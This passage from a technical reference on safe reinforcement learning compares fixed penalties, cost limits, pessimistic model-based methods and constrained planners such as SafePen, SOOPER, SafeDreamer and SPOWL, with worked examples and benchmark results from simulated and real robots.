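SafePen searches for a policy that maximises $R+\xi Q$, where $R$ is the expected reward and $\xi$ is the weight on safety. If $Q$ is below a threshold such as 0.9, the algorithm rejects the policy, increases $\xi$ by a constant factor and searches again. Otherwise, it runs the policy on the real system and adds the new data to the model. When $Q$ is well above the threshold, it also lowers $\xi$, so that the next search gives more weight to reward.

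In one test, a simulated car had to cross a junction without hitting another car. Over 48 training runs, SafePen had 30 collisions in 526 trials. With a fixed penalty and no check, weights of 1, 10 and 20 led to 614, 32 and 81 collisions in 720 trials each. SafePen's collision rate of 5.7% was slightly worse than the 4.4% of the best fixed weight, although it performed the task a little better. Its main advantage is that users don't need to know a good weight in advance. In one run, however, SafePen never found a policy that passed its check, so it never tried one.

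The results were similar for a simulated swimming robot with limits on its joint angles. A fixed weight of 1 gave a best return of 10.6 but violations in 7.4 of 10 episodes. A weight of 10 reduced violations to 0.3 of 10 episodes, but also reduced the return to 4.8. SafePen came between the two, with a return of 7.6 and violations in 1.0 of 10 episodes, matching the 10% risk its threshold allowed.

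A more practical test was to heat one room from 15°C to 20°C without letting the room next door, which shared its air supply, rise above 20.5°C. Both SafePen and a hand-tuned fixed penalty avoided all violations. SafePen's average temperature error was 0.95°C, compared with 1.24°C for the fixed penalty and 0.94°C for a controller that ignored the limit.

SafePen's check relies on its model, so if the Gaussian process makes wrong predictions with low uncertainty, an unsafe policy passes the check and $\xi$ may even fall. New data can correct the model afterwards, but unlike CAP, SafePen does not use observed violations to adjust the penalty directly.

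### Pessimistic about cost, optimistic about reward

LAMBDA, a method from *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022), evaluates a policy under several plausible models. It uses a favourable prediction of the policy's reward, because uncertainty about reward can be a reason to explore, and an unfavourable prediction of its cost, because uncertainty about cost calls for caution.

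Suppose the cost limit is 5 and the models predict that a new route will earn between 50 and 90 and cost between 1 and 4. The agent's usual route reliably earns 75. The agent tries the new route because it might earn 90 and its highest predicted cost is within the limit. If the route earns only 50, the agent loses 25 in reward but learns more about the route. The agent would reject another route that might cost 8, however much it might earn.

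Pessimism about cost can also keep the agent from collecting the data that would show a route to be safe. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a first phase in which the agent ignores the task reward. It chooses the policies the model is most uncertain about, but only from those that meet the cost limit under every plausible model. As the uncertainty shrinks, more policies qualify. In the second phase, the agent maximises task reward within the enlarged set.

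They prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs keeps its expected cost within the limit. The proof requires smooth dynamics, random noise of a known kind, a calibrated model and at least one policy that is safe from the start. They also prove that the agent finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. However, the number of exploratory episodes required grows with at least the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64.

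As and colleagues tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on a pendulum and on a cart that balances a pole. ActSafe incurred no cost during learning, while a version that used only the model's average prediction reached a higher reward but did incur cost. In these tests, they enforced the limit by subtracting a large fixed penalty for any excess in the worst predicted cost. A pessimistic method can therefore use a fixed penalty, provided that the penalty applies to a pessimistic estimate.

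Gaussian processes are hard to scale to images, so the method for robots that navigate by camera uses an ensemble of neural networks instead. It inflates the cost as CAP does, with a fixed weight that the designer chooses. Violations did not count during the agent's first 200,000 steps, about 4% of its training. After that, the agent committed far fewer violations than LAMBDA and earned slightly less reward on most tasks.

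The improvement came from both pessimism and ActSafe's optimiser, which used a logarithmic barrier, a term that grows steeply as the predicted cost approaches the limit. When As and colleagues replaced this optimiser with the Lagrangian method from LAMBDA, the agent no longer stayed within the limit throughout training. In another test, they changed a robot's motors and the floor's damping partway through learning. Without the barrier and the pessimism, the agent did not always adapt safely, but pessimism sometimes reduced its reward.

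### Falling back on a cautious policy

SOOPER, a more recent method from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), relies on a cautious policy that the designer supplies, for example one trained in a simulator. The agent can act freely as long as the cautious policy could still take over and finish the episode within the cost limit.

Before each action, the algorithm makes a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes that action and the cautious policy then takes over. It adds this estimate to the cost so far. Suppose the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 4. If the estimate is 5, the total is 9 and the agent can go ahead. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11 and the cautious policy acts instead. For the braking car, the cautious policy might be to brake early, and it would take over before a collision became unavoidable.

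The exact worst case over all plausible models is too hard to compute, so SOOPER also inflates the cost in proportion to the model's uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues derive a weight large enough to guarantee that the inflated cost is an upper bound. This weight grows with the number of state variables and, like the weight in CAP's theorem, contains the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 for $\gamma=0.99$.

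The agent trains on imagined rollouts that end when the cautious policy would take over. It then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would earn from there. If the cautious policy would earn 50 and the agent can earn 80 within the limit, it learns to do so. Unlike SMBPO, SOOPER has no terminal cost to choose, because the cautious policy takes over before the agent reaches the limit.

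To encourage exploration, the agent also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Uncertainty thus raises a plan's estimated cost but also makes the plan more attractive. The bonus removes the need for ActSafe's separate first phase, in which the agent may earn very little reward. Under assumptions similar to those of ActSafe, Wendl and colleagues prove that the agent stays within the limit in every episode with high probability, and that its average loss of reward compared with the best safe policy shrinks towards zero.

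SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those on which the cautious policy had trained. On each task, it earned at least about as much reward as any other method that stayed within the limit. SOOPER was also used to train a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, choosing an action 60 times a second. Over five training runs, the car's reward rose to roughly twice that of the initial policy, and the car stayed within the limit throughout.

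The method depends heavily on the cautious policy. The proof requires this policy's expected cost from every state to be no higher than that of the best policy for the constrained task. A policy that is safe on familiar roads may not meet this condition after the agent has driven somewhere new. The proof also assumes calibrated uncertainty, which the experiments approximate with the disagreement among an ensemble of networks. The limit applies to the expected cost of an episode, and Wendl and colleagues leave a high-probability guarantee of avoiding particular states to future work.

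## A fixed penalty compared with a cost limit

CAP and SOOPER keep the expected cost of an episode within a limit, while SMBPO applies a fixed penalty for each accident. Both formulations have the same best policies if the designer tolerates no accidents, but the best policies can differ if the designer accepts some risk.

### When no violation is allowed

*Safe Value Functions* measures the risk of a policy as $\gamma^{t_f}$, where $t_f$ is the number of steps before it fails. With $\gamma=0.99$, a failure after 100 steps gives a risk of 0.37, and one after 1,000 steps gives a risk of 0.00004. Only a policy that never fails has a risk of exactly zero.

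A cost limit of zero confines the agent to safe states, where it faces an ordinary task with the unsafe actions removed. A large enough penalty has the same effect because it makes every unsafe action worth less than a safe one.

With a zero limit, the Lagrangian method also becomes a penalty method, because the multiplier $\lambda$, like $\kappa$ in CAP, can rise but never fall. Each accident raises $\lambda$ until the agent stops having them. SMBPO calculates its penalty in advance, whereas here the accidents determine it. Suppose a penalty of 50 is needed to prevent a car's collisions, and the car has one collision per episode on average. If each update adds 0.035 per collision, $\lambda$ takes about 1,430 updates to rise from 0 to 50. If the policy keeps some randomness, occasional accidents will keep raising $\lambda$ past the required value.

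### When some risk is allowed

*Safe Value Functions* uses a small example to show how a fixed penalty and a cost limit differ. An agent in a safe state has two actions. One keeps it there and earns nothing. The other earns a reward of 1 but leads to failure, and one step later the agent incurs a penalty $p$. The discount factor is 0.1, and the discounted risk must not exceed 0.01.

Let $\theta$ be the probability of the risky action. The expected reward and the risk are both $\gamma\theta$, or $0.1\theta$. The constrained agent maximises $0.1\theta$ while keeping $0.1\theta$ at or below 0.01, so its best choice is $\theta=0.1$. The penalised agent instead maximises

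$$\gamma\theta-\gamma^2p\,\theta=0.1\,\theta\,(1-0.1p)$$

With $p=9$, the bracket is positive, so the agent always takes the risk, and the risk is ten times the limit. With $p=11$, the bracket is negative, and the agent never takes the risk or earns anything. Only $p=10$ makes $\theta=0.1$ a best choice, but then the bracket is zero and every probability from 0 to 1 scores the same. An agent trained with this penalty may be reckless or needlessly timid. (These formulas treat the choice as made once. If the agent chooses again at every step, the best probability is 1/11, but the matching penalty is still 10.)

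Raising the limit to 0.05 changes the right probability to 0.5 but leaves the matching penalty at 10. The penalty therefore doesn't reflect how much risk the designer accepts. The two gaits from the beginning of this reference have the same problem. At a penalty of 300 per fall, the fast and slow gaits have equal value, so the agent has no reason to use the fast one half the time.

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so a penalised agent has no reason to randomise between two actions unless they are equally good. Under a positive risk limit, however, the best policy often has to choose between actions at random.

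The example is a worst case because reward rises with risk at a constant rate. Suppose instead that a robot with an expected cost of $c$ can earn a reward of $20\sqrt{c}$. A penalty of 5 per unit of cost then has a single best choice, $c=4$, which is the same choice the robot would make under a limit of 4. But the designer has to know how reward depends on cost to find the right penalty. With a penalty of 4, the robot's expected cost would be 6.25.

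### Why strong duality does not prevent this

Constrained reinforcement learning has strong duality, also called a zero duality gap. This means that the best return within the cost limit $d$ equals $\min_{\lambda\ge0}\max_{\pi}\,[J(\pi)-\lambda(J_c(\pi)-d)]$.

In the example, this highest value is

$$g(\lambda)=\max_{0\le\theta\le1}\big[0.1\,\theta\,(1-\lambda)+0.01\,\lambda\big]$$

It is 0.1 at $\lambda=0$, 0.055 at $\lambda=0.5$, 0.01 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.02 at $\lambda=2$. The lowest value is 0.01, which is exactly what the constrained agent earns with $\theta=0.1$. (Here $\lambda=1$ corresponds to $p=10$, because the penalty arrives a step after the failure.)

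So there is no duality gap, but the theorem only compares the optimal values of the two problems. At $\lambda=1$, the choices $\theta=0$, $\theta=0.1$ and $\theta=1$ all score 0.01 on the penalised problem. Strong duality guarantees that at least one of the best policies for the penalised problem also solves the constrained one, but an algorithm may find another that doesn't.

Adjusting $\lambda$ during training does not remove the difficulty. While $\lambda$ is below 1, the agent learns to take the risk every time, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent learns never to take the risk, so $\lambda$ falls. The average over training may be close to the limit even though each policy either always or never takes the risk. A designer who keeps only the last policy gets one of these extremes, but one who draws at random from several saved policies can come close to the right mixture.

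### What constrained methods do when an accident threatens

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that Lagrangian relaxation usually trains one critic for reward and another for cost. If an action's expected cost is above average for its state, the update makes that action less likely, and more so when $\lambda$ is high. PPO-Lagrangian applies this to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a model-free algorithm that restricts how much each update changes the policy. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes how it sets $\lambda$ by comparing the mean cost of recent episodes with the limit. The method does not block unsafe actions as they happen, so it won't stop an agent that is about to hit a wall, though the collision will affect later updates.

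Because $\lambda$ adds up past excesses, it tends to overshoot. Suppose the limit is 10 and four successive batches of episodes have mean costs of 20, 15, 12 and 10. If $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises by 0.1 per unit of excess, it is 1.0, 1.5, 1.7 and 1.7 after each batch. It is highest when the cost reaches the limit, so it keeps pushing the cost down and the agent becomes too cautious. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that this kind of update reacts only after a violation and can lag further behind the policy when cost estimates arrive late.

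Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat this as a control problem. Engineers call a correction based on accumulated error integral control, and they often add proportional and derivative terms to damp the oscillations. The resulting update is

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\xi+K_I\,I+K_D\,\Delta\big)$$

where $\xi$ is the current excess over the limit, $I$ is its running total and $\Delta$ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The $K$s are weights that the designer chooses. With $K_P=K_I=0.1$ and $K_D=0$, the four batches give values of 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.7, so $\lambda$ begins to fall before the cost reaches the limit. The derivative term can also raise $\lambda$ when costs are climbing but still within the limit.

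Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) applies the limit to each policy update. It estimates how a small change in the policy would affect reward and cost, then chooses the change that gains the most reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. A cap on the size of the change, known as a trust region, helps keep these estimates accurate. If no change within this cap would satisfy the limit, CPO ignores reward and takes a step that reduces cost. The estimates can still be wrong, and Jiang and colleagues attribute poor enforcement of the limit to such errors. In the benchmark *GUARD* (2023), methods of this type tended to keep reward high but sacrifice safety, particularly on robots with many joints.

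Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO; Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor) subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and slowly adjusts the multiplier. In the version that Thomas and colleagues used as a baseline, the amount subtracted depends on a safety critic, a network that estimates the risk of a future violation. The agent therefore loses reward for approaching danger even in episodes that end safely, but the method does not block risky actions.

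Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, use a safety critic to block actions as well. Their method, safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL), first trains the critic in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator. The critic learns from the equation

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=c(s)+(1-c(s))\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big]$$

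where $c(s)$ is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. The agent may choose only actions whose estimated risk is at or below a threshold. When it moves on to the real task, it keeps this filter and also trains its policy with a Lagrange multiplier on risk. The critic learns from episodes in which the filter was active. With data from the early, reckless policies, even a careful action could look dangerous because of what those policies did next.

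*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) divides the work between two policies. The task policy pursues only reward, and the recovery policy learns only to reduce risk. When the task policy proposes an action above the risk threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The algorithm then records the outcome as if the task policy's action had caused it. For example, if the task policy proposes pushing through a pile of blocks and the recovery policy backs the robot away, the task policy learns that proposing the push moves the robot backwards. Without this relabelling, it might keep proposing the push. The recovery policy and the critic that estimates risk are first trained on a stored set of violations, so the robot can detect some dangers before it begins the task.

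Both SQRL and Recovery RL depend on how early the safety critic can detect an accident. If a fall is certain in $k$ steps, the equation gives a risk of $\gamma_{\text{safe}}^k$. For the hopper, Thomas and colleagues selected $\gamma_{\text{safe}}=0.6$ and a threshold of 0.3. A certain fall two steps away has a risk of 0.36 and triggers a response, but at three steps the risk is only 0.22, which is below the threshold. The limit is also two steps for the half-cheetah, three for the ant and one for the humanoid. Even the most cautious combination they considered, 0.7 and 0.2, triggers a response at most four steps before a certain fall.

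These figures assume an exact critic. Such a critic allows an action that makes a fall unavoidable five steps later, and by the time it flags the danger, no recovery policy can prevent the fall. SMBPO discounts its penalty by only 1% per step, so a fall five steps away still carries 95% of the full penalty.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

A heavy penalty can keep an agent within a budget if the agent tracks how much of the budget is left, as in the grid and highway experiments of Jiang and colleagues. Their agent receives no penalty until its total cost exceeds the budget. The penalty on that step is $\lambda$ times the total cost so far, and on each later step it is $\lambda$ times that step's cost. If the budget is 10 and the agent has already used 9, a shortcut with a cost of 2 incurs a penalty of $11\lambda$. The same shortcut incurs no penalty at the start of the episode.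 The algorithm also divides each penalty by $\gamma^t$ to cancel the discounting, so that a late overrun counts as much as an early one.

Designers sometimes want the strictness of a very large $\lambda$, which rules out exceeding the cost limit in any episode. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an electric car that must not run out of charge before it reaches a charging station, so staying within the limit on average is not enough.

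With a finite $\lambda$, some episodes may exceed the budget, but a short argument limits how many. Let $\Psi^*$ be the best return without any constraint, and $\bar\Psi$ the best return when every episode stays within the budget $c_{\max}$. A policy that never overspends pays no penalty, so the best policy under penalties must score at least $\bar\Psi$. Its return before penalties is at most $\Psi^*$, so its expected penalty is at most $\Psi^*-\bar\Psi$. Each overspending episode incurs a penalty of at least $\lambda c_{\max}$. Therefore

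$$P(\text{overspending})\le\frac{\Psi^*-\bar\Psi}{\lambda\,c_{\max}}$$

If the two returns are 100 and 60 and the budget is 10, then $\lambda=80$ keeps the probability at or below 5%.

Jiang and colleagues also derive a value of $\lambda$ that keeps the average cost within the budget. But if some policy can incur a cost exactly equal to the budget in every episode, their formula divides by zero and gives no finite value.

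Adding the budget to the state replaces a limit on average risk with a limit on each episode. This suits costs that build up gradually, such as wear or energy use, but it does not solve the two-action example. A single failure there far exceeds a budget of 0.01, so a heavy penalty rules out the risky action altogether.

*Saute RL* (2022) uses the same idea. It adds the remaining budget to the state and replaces the task reward with a penalty once the budget has run out. On a task where a simulated car drives to a series of goals, Saute RL had an average safety cost of 0.22 during training, compared with 16.8 for CPO and 13.7 for PID Lagrangian, and task scores were similar. The cost was zero in at least 99% of episodes, so the remaining episodes must have had an average cost of at least 22.

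### Constrained training inside a learned model

A Lagrangian method can also train on data simulated by a learned model. Jayant and Bhatnagar's MBPPO-Lagrangian (2022) fits an ensemble of models to the agent's experience and applies PPO-Lagrangian to rollouts from those models. According to *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025), this work showed that a learned model can speed up convergence while maintaining safety guarantees.

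*SafeDreamer* (2023) combines the Lagrangian method with a learned model in two ways. One version plans at every step and adjusts its multiplier with the PID rule. The other trains a policy on imagined rollouts using an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess cost.

A fixed penalty suits short rollouts better than a cost limit does. A fall incurs the same penalty in a ten-step rollout as in a full episode, but a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps doesn't determine how much cost is acceptable in any ten of them. An even split would allow 0.25, but a robot might reasonably incur all of its cost while crossing one difficult patch. The algorithm therefore needs a cost critic to estimate the cost incurred after the rollout ends, and the critic's errors add to the model's.

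The behaviour of $\lambda$ also depends on whether the algorithm updates it from predicted or real costs. Suppose the limit is 10, the true cost is 14 and the model predicts 8. If the algorithm uses the predicted cost, $\lambda$ falls even though the agent is exceeding the limit. If it uses the real cost, $\lambda$ rises, and the extra caution partly compensates for the model's error. As with CAP's adaptive $\kappa$, this correction happens only after real violations.

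### How sensitive the results are to λ

Spoor and colleagues measured the effect of $\lambda$ on eight simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. In four, a small robot moves on a flat surface and must avoid certain areas or objects. The other four reward walking robots for moving fast but set a speed limit. For each task, Spoor and colleagues trained PPO with 25 fixed values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10, ten times each, for 35 million steps per run. Return and cost both depended strongly on $\lambda$, and the best value varied with the task and the limit.

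They then compared the fixed value that best matched each limit with a multiplier that the algorithm updates, either by adding the excess or by the PID rule. The results below are averages over the last 5% of training for four of their sixteen combinations of task and limit.

| Task and cost limit | Fixed λ: return / cost | Simple update: return / cost | PID update: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
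| PointGoal, 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| PointGoal, 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292 / 6.3 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6 |
| Ant, 400 | 4,023 / 506 | 2,727 / 323 | 2,204 / 377 |

The average cost exceeded the limit in four of the sixteen combinations with the simple update and in seven with each of the other two. With the simple update, it never exceeded the limit by more than about 11%, but with the PID rule on PointGoal, it was nearly three times the limit of 10. However, Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, with no derivative term, so more tuning might improve the result. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between a PID multiplier and an ordinary one even after considerable tuning.

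A fixed $\lambda$ was also unreliable across repeated runs. On the ant task with a cost limit of 25, the average return was −2,602, with a standard deviation of 6,697 over ten runs. Both automatic updates gave average returns above 3,300 in the same setting, with standard deviations below 75. These penalties apply to costs that the robot can incur at many steps, so the result does not directly apply to a one-off penalty for a fall.

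The robots in SMBPO's experiments also needed very different settings. For Lagrangian relaxation, Thomas and colleagues considered values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and chose 1,000 for the hopper and half-cheetah but 1 for the ant and humanoid. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that adapt from their recent history without retraining. It tried eight fixed values from 0.3 to 1,000 to find the largest value up to which agents kept at least 75% of their unpenalised return. On a car-driving task, none of the eight values met this condition.

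Updating $\lambda$ automatically means choosing a step size instead, and *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* found that PPO-Lagrangian and RCPO are also sensitive to the step size. Some methods train a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state, so that the agent can be cautious only where it needs to be. But adjusting the multiplier for one state also affects other states, which makes the oscillations worse, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that PID multipliers still oscillate and cause frequent violations. Their update, which uses another technique from control engineering, reduced violations by up to 74% in their tests.

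### Choosing between a price and a limit

A fixed penalty has clear advantages for catastrophic failures, where no positive budget makes sense. It applies before the first collision, whereas a multiplier that starts at zero rises only after one. A fixed penalty also cannot oscillate, and the designer can set it higher than necessary, though this slows learning somewhat.

For tolerable costs, a limit is easier to interpret than a fixed penalty. An engineer can discuss a requirement such as "at most 25 steps in a hazard zone per episode" with a client. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change what the limit means, whereas a fixed penalty would have to double too. The limit still has to be chosen carefully. On PointGoal, raising it from 10 to 25 more than tripled the return with the simple update. On the hopper, raising it from 25 to 400 left the return at 1,683 while the cost rose from 25 to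 358.

When a limit applies to the average cost, individual training runs can also exceed it. On a task in which the robot circles within a bounded area, the PID rule had an average cost of 23.4 against a limit of 25, with a standard deviation of 6.6 between runs. If the runs' costs follow a bell curve, about 40% of runs break the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need. For only 5% of runs to break the limit with the same spread, the average cost would have to be about 14.

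## Discarding unsafe plans instead of penalising them

Penalties and cost limits both shape a policy during training. An agent that plans at every step can instead use its learned model to simulate many possible plans, discard those that look unsafe and carry out the most rewarding of the rest. The designer still has to choose a threshold for what counts as safe, but doesn't have to decide how to weigh accidents against reward.

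### The cross-entropy method

A plan is a sequence of actions. For a robot with two motors that looks ten steps ahead, it consists of 20 numbers, which is too many to try every combination. The cross-entropy method searches by sampling. It keeps a bell curve for each of the 20 numbers and repeats three steps:

1. Draw several hundred plans from the curves and predict the outcome of each with the learned model.
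2. Keep the few plans with the highest predicted reward, called the elites.
3. Give each curve the mean and standard deviation of the elites.

If the elites' first actions average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, most of the next round's plans will start with an action near 0.6. After a few rounds, the agent takes the first action of the resulting plan and starts a new search.

The constrained version, which Wen and Topcu published in 2018, chooses elites by discarding every plan whose predicted cost is above the threshold and picking the plans with the highest reward from the rest. If too few plans qualify, it ignores reward and keeps the plans with the lowest predicted cost, so that the next round starts from safer plans. CAP uses the same kind of planner but replaces the predicted cost with its inflated cost.

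### Five candidate plans

Suppose a robot that moves 20 cm per step has to pass a circular hazard with a radius of 50 cm. Five sampled plans all go round the hazard to the left, at different distances from its centre. The rewards are invented.

| Plan | Distance from centre (cm) | Predicted reward | Steps in hazard | Score with a penalty of 10 per step | Passes a filter that allows no steps in the hazard |
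|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 5 | −40 | No |
| B | 30 | 9 | 4 | −31 | No |
| C | 40 | 8 | 3 | −22 | No |
| D | 55 | 7 | 0 | 7 | Yes |
| E | 65 | 6 | 0 | 6 | Yes |

Both methods choose D. If the samples had not included D and E, both would have chosen C, the filter because C has the lowest cost and the penalty because C has the highest score. With a penalty of only 0.5 per step, however, A would score 7.5, which is higher than D's score.

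The methods also differ if the designer tolerates three steps in the hazard. The filter then chooses C, but no per-step penalty leads to that choice, because C beats D only if the penalty is below 1/3 and beats A only if it is above 1.

Even when both methods rank the same plan first, they can search in different places next. Suppose the planner keeps four elites. With the heavy penalty, it keeps B, C, D and E, whose average distance is 47.5 cm, so the next round centres on a route through the edge of the hazard. The filter keeps only D and E, whose average distance is 60 cm.

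Even after a planner discards unsafe plans, averaging the remaining ones can produce an unsafe plan. If one safe plan passes 55 cm to the left of an obstacle and another passes 55 cm to the right, their average goes straight through it. A planner should therefore check that the average plan is safe before using it, or carry out the best safe plan it sampled instead.

### The robust version

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, adapted the filter to an uncertain model. They simulate each plan with all $B$ networks of an ensemble and calculate

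$$R=\sum_t\gamma^t\,\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B} r(s^b_{t+1}),\qquad C=\sum_t\beta^t\,\max_b\, c(s^b_{t+1})$$

where $s^b$ is the state that network $b$ predicts and $c$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The planner averages the predicted rewards but uses the worst predicted cost at each step. If three of four networks predict that the robot will miss the hazard and the fourth predicts that it will touch it, the planner discards the plan, however rewarding it is. It considers the cheapest plans only when none of the samples is free of violations.

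The discount factor for cost, $\beta$, is 0.4. It matters only when the planner has to fall back on minimising cost, because it doesn't change which plans are free of violations. A plan that touches the hazard only at its first step has a cost of 1, while one that touches it only at the fifth has a cost of about 0.03. The planner therefore favours plans that delay a violation, which gives it a few more steps to find a way to avoid it.

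The agent also has to learn which states are unsafe. Violations are rare in its data, so a classifier could be right nearly all the time by labelling every state safe. Liu and colleagues store safe and unsafe examples separately and limit the ratio between them in training.

They compared the filter with two planners that subtract a large penalty for each violation. One used the ordinary cross-entropy method, and the other took the best of 5,000 random plans. The table gives violations in the first 10,000 training steps on four navigation tasks, averaged over three runs.

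| Task | Filter | Penalty, cross-entropy | Penalty, random plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, level 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point robot, level 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car, level 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car, level 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how elites are chosen, as in the example above. They argue that few samples are safe near a hazard, so the penalty method fills up its elites with unsafe ones. But their planner kept 12 elites out of 500 samples, so this can happen only when fewer than 12 samples look safe. Their explanation also cannot account for the result with random plans, because the random planner has no elites and still committed about as many violations.

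A simpler explanation is that the penalty was too small. The penalised planners earned slightly more reward than the filter, which suggests that they sometimes chose an unsafe plan because it scored higher even after the penalty. The paper describes the penalty only as large and reports no test of other sizes. The experiment shows that the filter worked well without tuning how much weight to give safety violations relative to reward, but not that it would beat a penalty of the right size.

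### How SafeDreamer sets its threshold

*SafeDreamer* applies the constrained method to robots that navigate by camera. Its model compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how that list will change. To choose each action, the planner samples 500 plans of 15 steps and refines them over six rounds.

The designer sets the threshold for a whole episode, so the planner scales up the predicted cost of each plan. For a plan with a total cost of $C_H$ over $H$ steps, in an episode of $L$ steps, the condition is

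$$\frac{C_H}{H}\,L<b$$

On image tasks $b$ is 2. For an episode of 1,000 steps, the predicted cost over 15 steps must then be below 0.03, so a single clearly predicted collision, with a cost of 1, rules out a plan. With a threshold of zero, no plan would qualify, because the cost model predicts tiny positive costs even in safe states, and the planner would become too conservative to learn the task.

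One version of SafeDreamer combines the filter with a penalty. If enough plans pass the filter, the planner ranks them by predicted reward minus $\lambda$ times a cost critic's estimate of their long-run cost. The penalty covers dangers more than 15 steps ahead, which the filter misses. On a task with many obstacles, this version was more cautious than the filter alone.

### SPOWL: a threshold taken from the policy

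*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) presents SPOWL, in which a policy supplies the planner's threshold. SPOWL also predicts in a latent state, but it doesn't learn to reconstruct the robot's observations. Adding reconstruction to its training lowered reward and did not improve safety.

The policy learns from an augmented Lagrangian with a limit of 0.1 on its long-run cost. At each step, the planner then works as follows:

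1. It simulates three-step plans, some from the policy and some from the bell curves of the cross-entropy method. For each plan, it adds the critics' estimates of the reward and cost after the third step.
2. It averages the predicted reward and cost of the policy's own plans. These averages are the thresholds.
3. It keeps only plans that earn at least the average reward at no more than the average cost, and picks the most rewarding as elites. If none qualifies, it uses the policy's plans.
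4. After the last round, it compares the planned action with the policy's action. The agent carries out the planned action only if the critics rate it at least as good on both reward and cost.

Suppose the policy's plans have an average reward of 40 and an average cost of 6. A plan with a reward of 44 and a cost of 5 qualifies. A plan with a reward of 50 and a cost of 7 does not, nor does one with a reward of 38 and a cost of 1, even though it is much safer than average.

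The threshold tightens as the policy becomes safer. Early in training it gives little protection, because a plan with a cost of 19 qualifies if the policy's own plans average 20. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that SPOWL can violate safety constraints before it has learned a good policy.

### The filter's own trade-off

Latyshev and colleagues tested the moving threshold by replacing it with fixed ones. They tried thresholds of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 25 when the cost estimate included the critic's prediction for everything after the third step, and 0.01, 0.1 and 1 when it counted only the three planned steps. The paper plots the results as curves and gives no numerical results for each threshold.

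With the long-run estimate, learning almost stopped at low thresholds, while violations rose steeply at higher ones. Early in training the policy is unsafe, so the critic predicts high costs for nearly every plan. If the estimates are around 20 and the threshold is 5, no plan qualifies. The planner then keeps choosing the plans with the lowest predicted costs, which may hardly move the robot. Performance improved only once the average estimate had fallen below the threshold.

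The short-run estimate had the opposite bias. Unsafe examples are scarce at first, so the model predicts few violations and the agent explores freely. The agent earned reward sooner, but a threshold of 1 allows about one violation in every three steps, or roughly 70 in a 200-step episode. Only very small thresholds kept the agent safe, and these reduced its reward considerably.

A fixed threshold can therefore fail in the same two ways as a fixed penalty. SPOWL's moving threshold balanced safety and reward better in these tests.

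The cost critic also must not overestimate or underestimate costs. SPOWL trains several critics and averages their estimates. Using the highest estimate as the training target made predicted costs too high and worsened the results, while using the lowest led to dangerous violations. Within the three planned steps, however, SPOWL uses the ensemble's highest predicted cost, as Liu and colleagues do. An overestimate does less harm there because it doesn't become the target for further estimates.

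### When a plan is better than a policy

Latyshev and colleagues also ran SPOWL with only its planner and with only its policy. The planner earned more reward than the policy on a simple navigation task, where the model learned the dynamics quickly. Planning also helped a robot push a box without getting into dangerous positions. On a four-legged robot, which is harder to model, the policy improved much faster, and the planner caught up only near the end of training. The planner had fewer violations at first, but mainly because the robot could not yet walk in a chosen direction.

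Switching between the two worked better than either alone on most tasks, and more than 60% of actions came from the planner. The comparison covers only the training budget used, and results on the four-legged robot suggest that the balance depends on how far the model's training has progressed.

*SafeDreamer* also found that planning worked better on some tasks and a trained policy on others. Its planner earned more reward than its trained policy among moving obstacles, where up-to-date predictions help. In a pushing task, the policy learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push quickly. The planners had difficulty finding this method, perhaps because they could try only a limited number of short plans.

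### Computing time and blindness beyond the horizon

Thomas and colleagues chose to train a policy because planning may be too slow for a real-time robot and a short plan can miss later rewards. With SafeDreamer's settings, planning one action requires 45,000 predictions (six rounds of 500 plans with 15 steps each).

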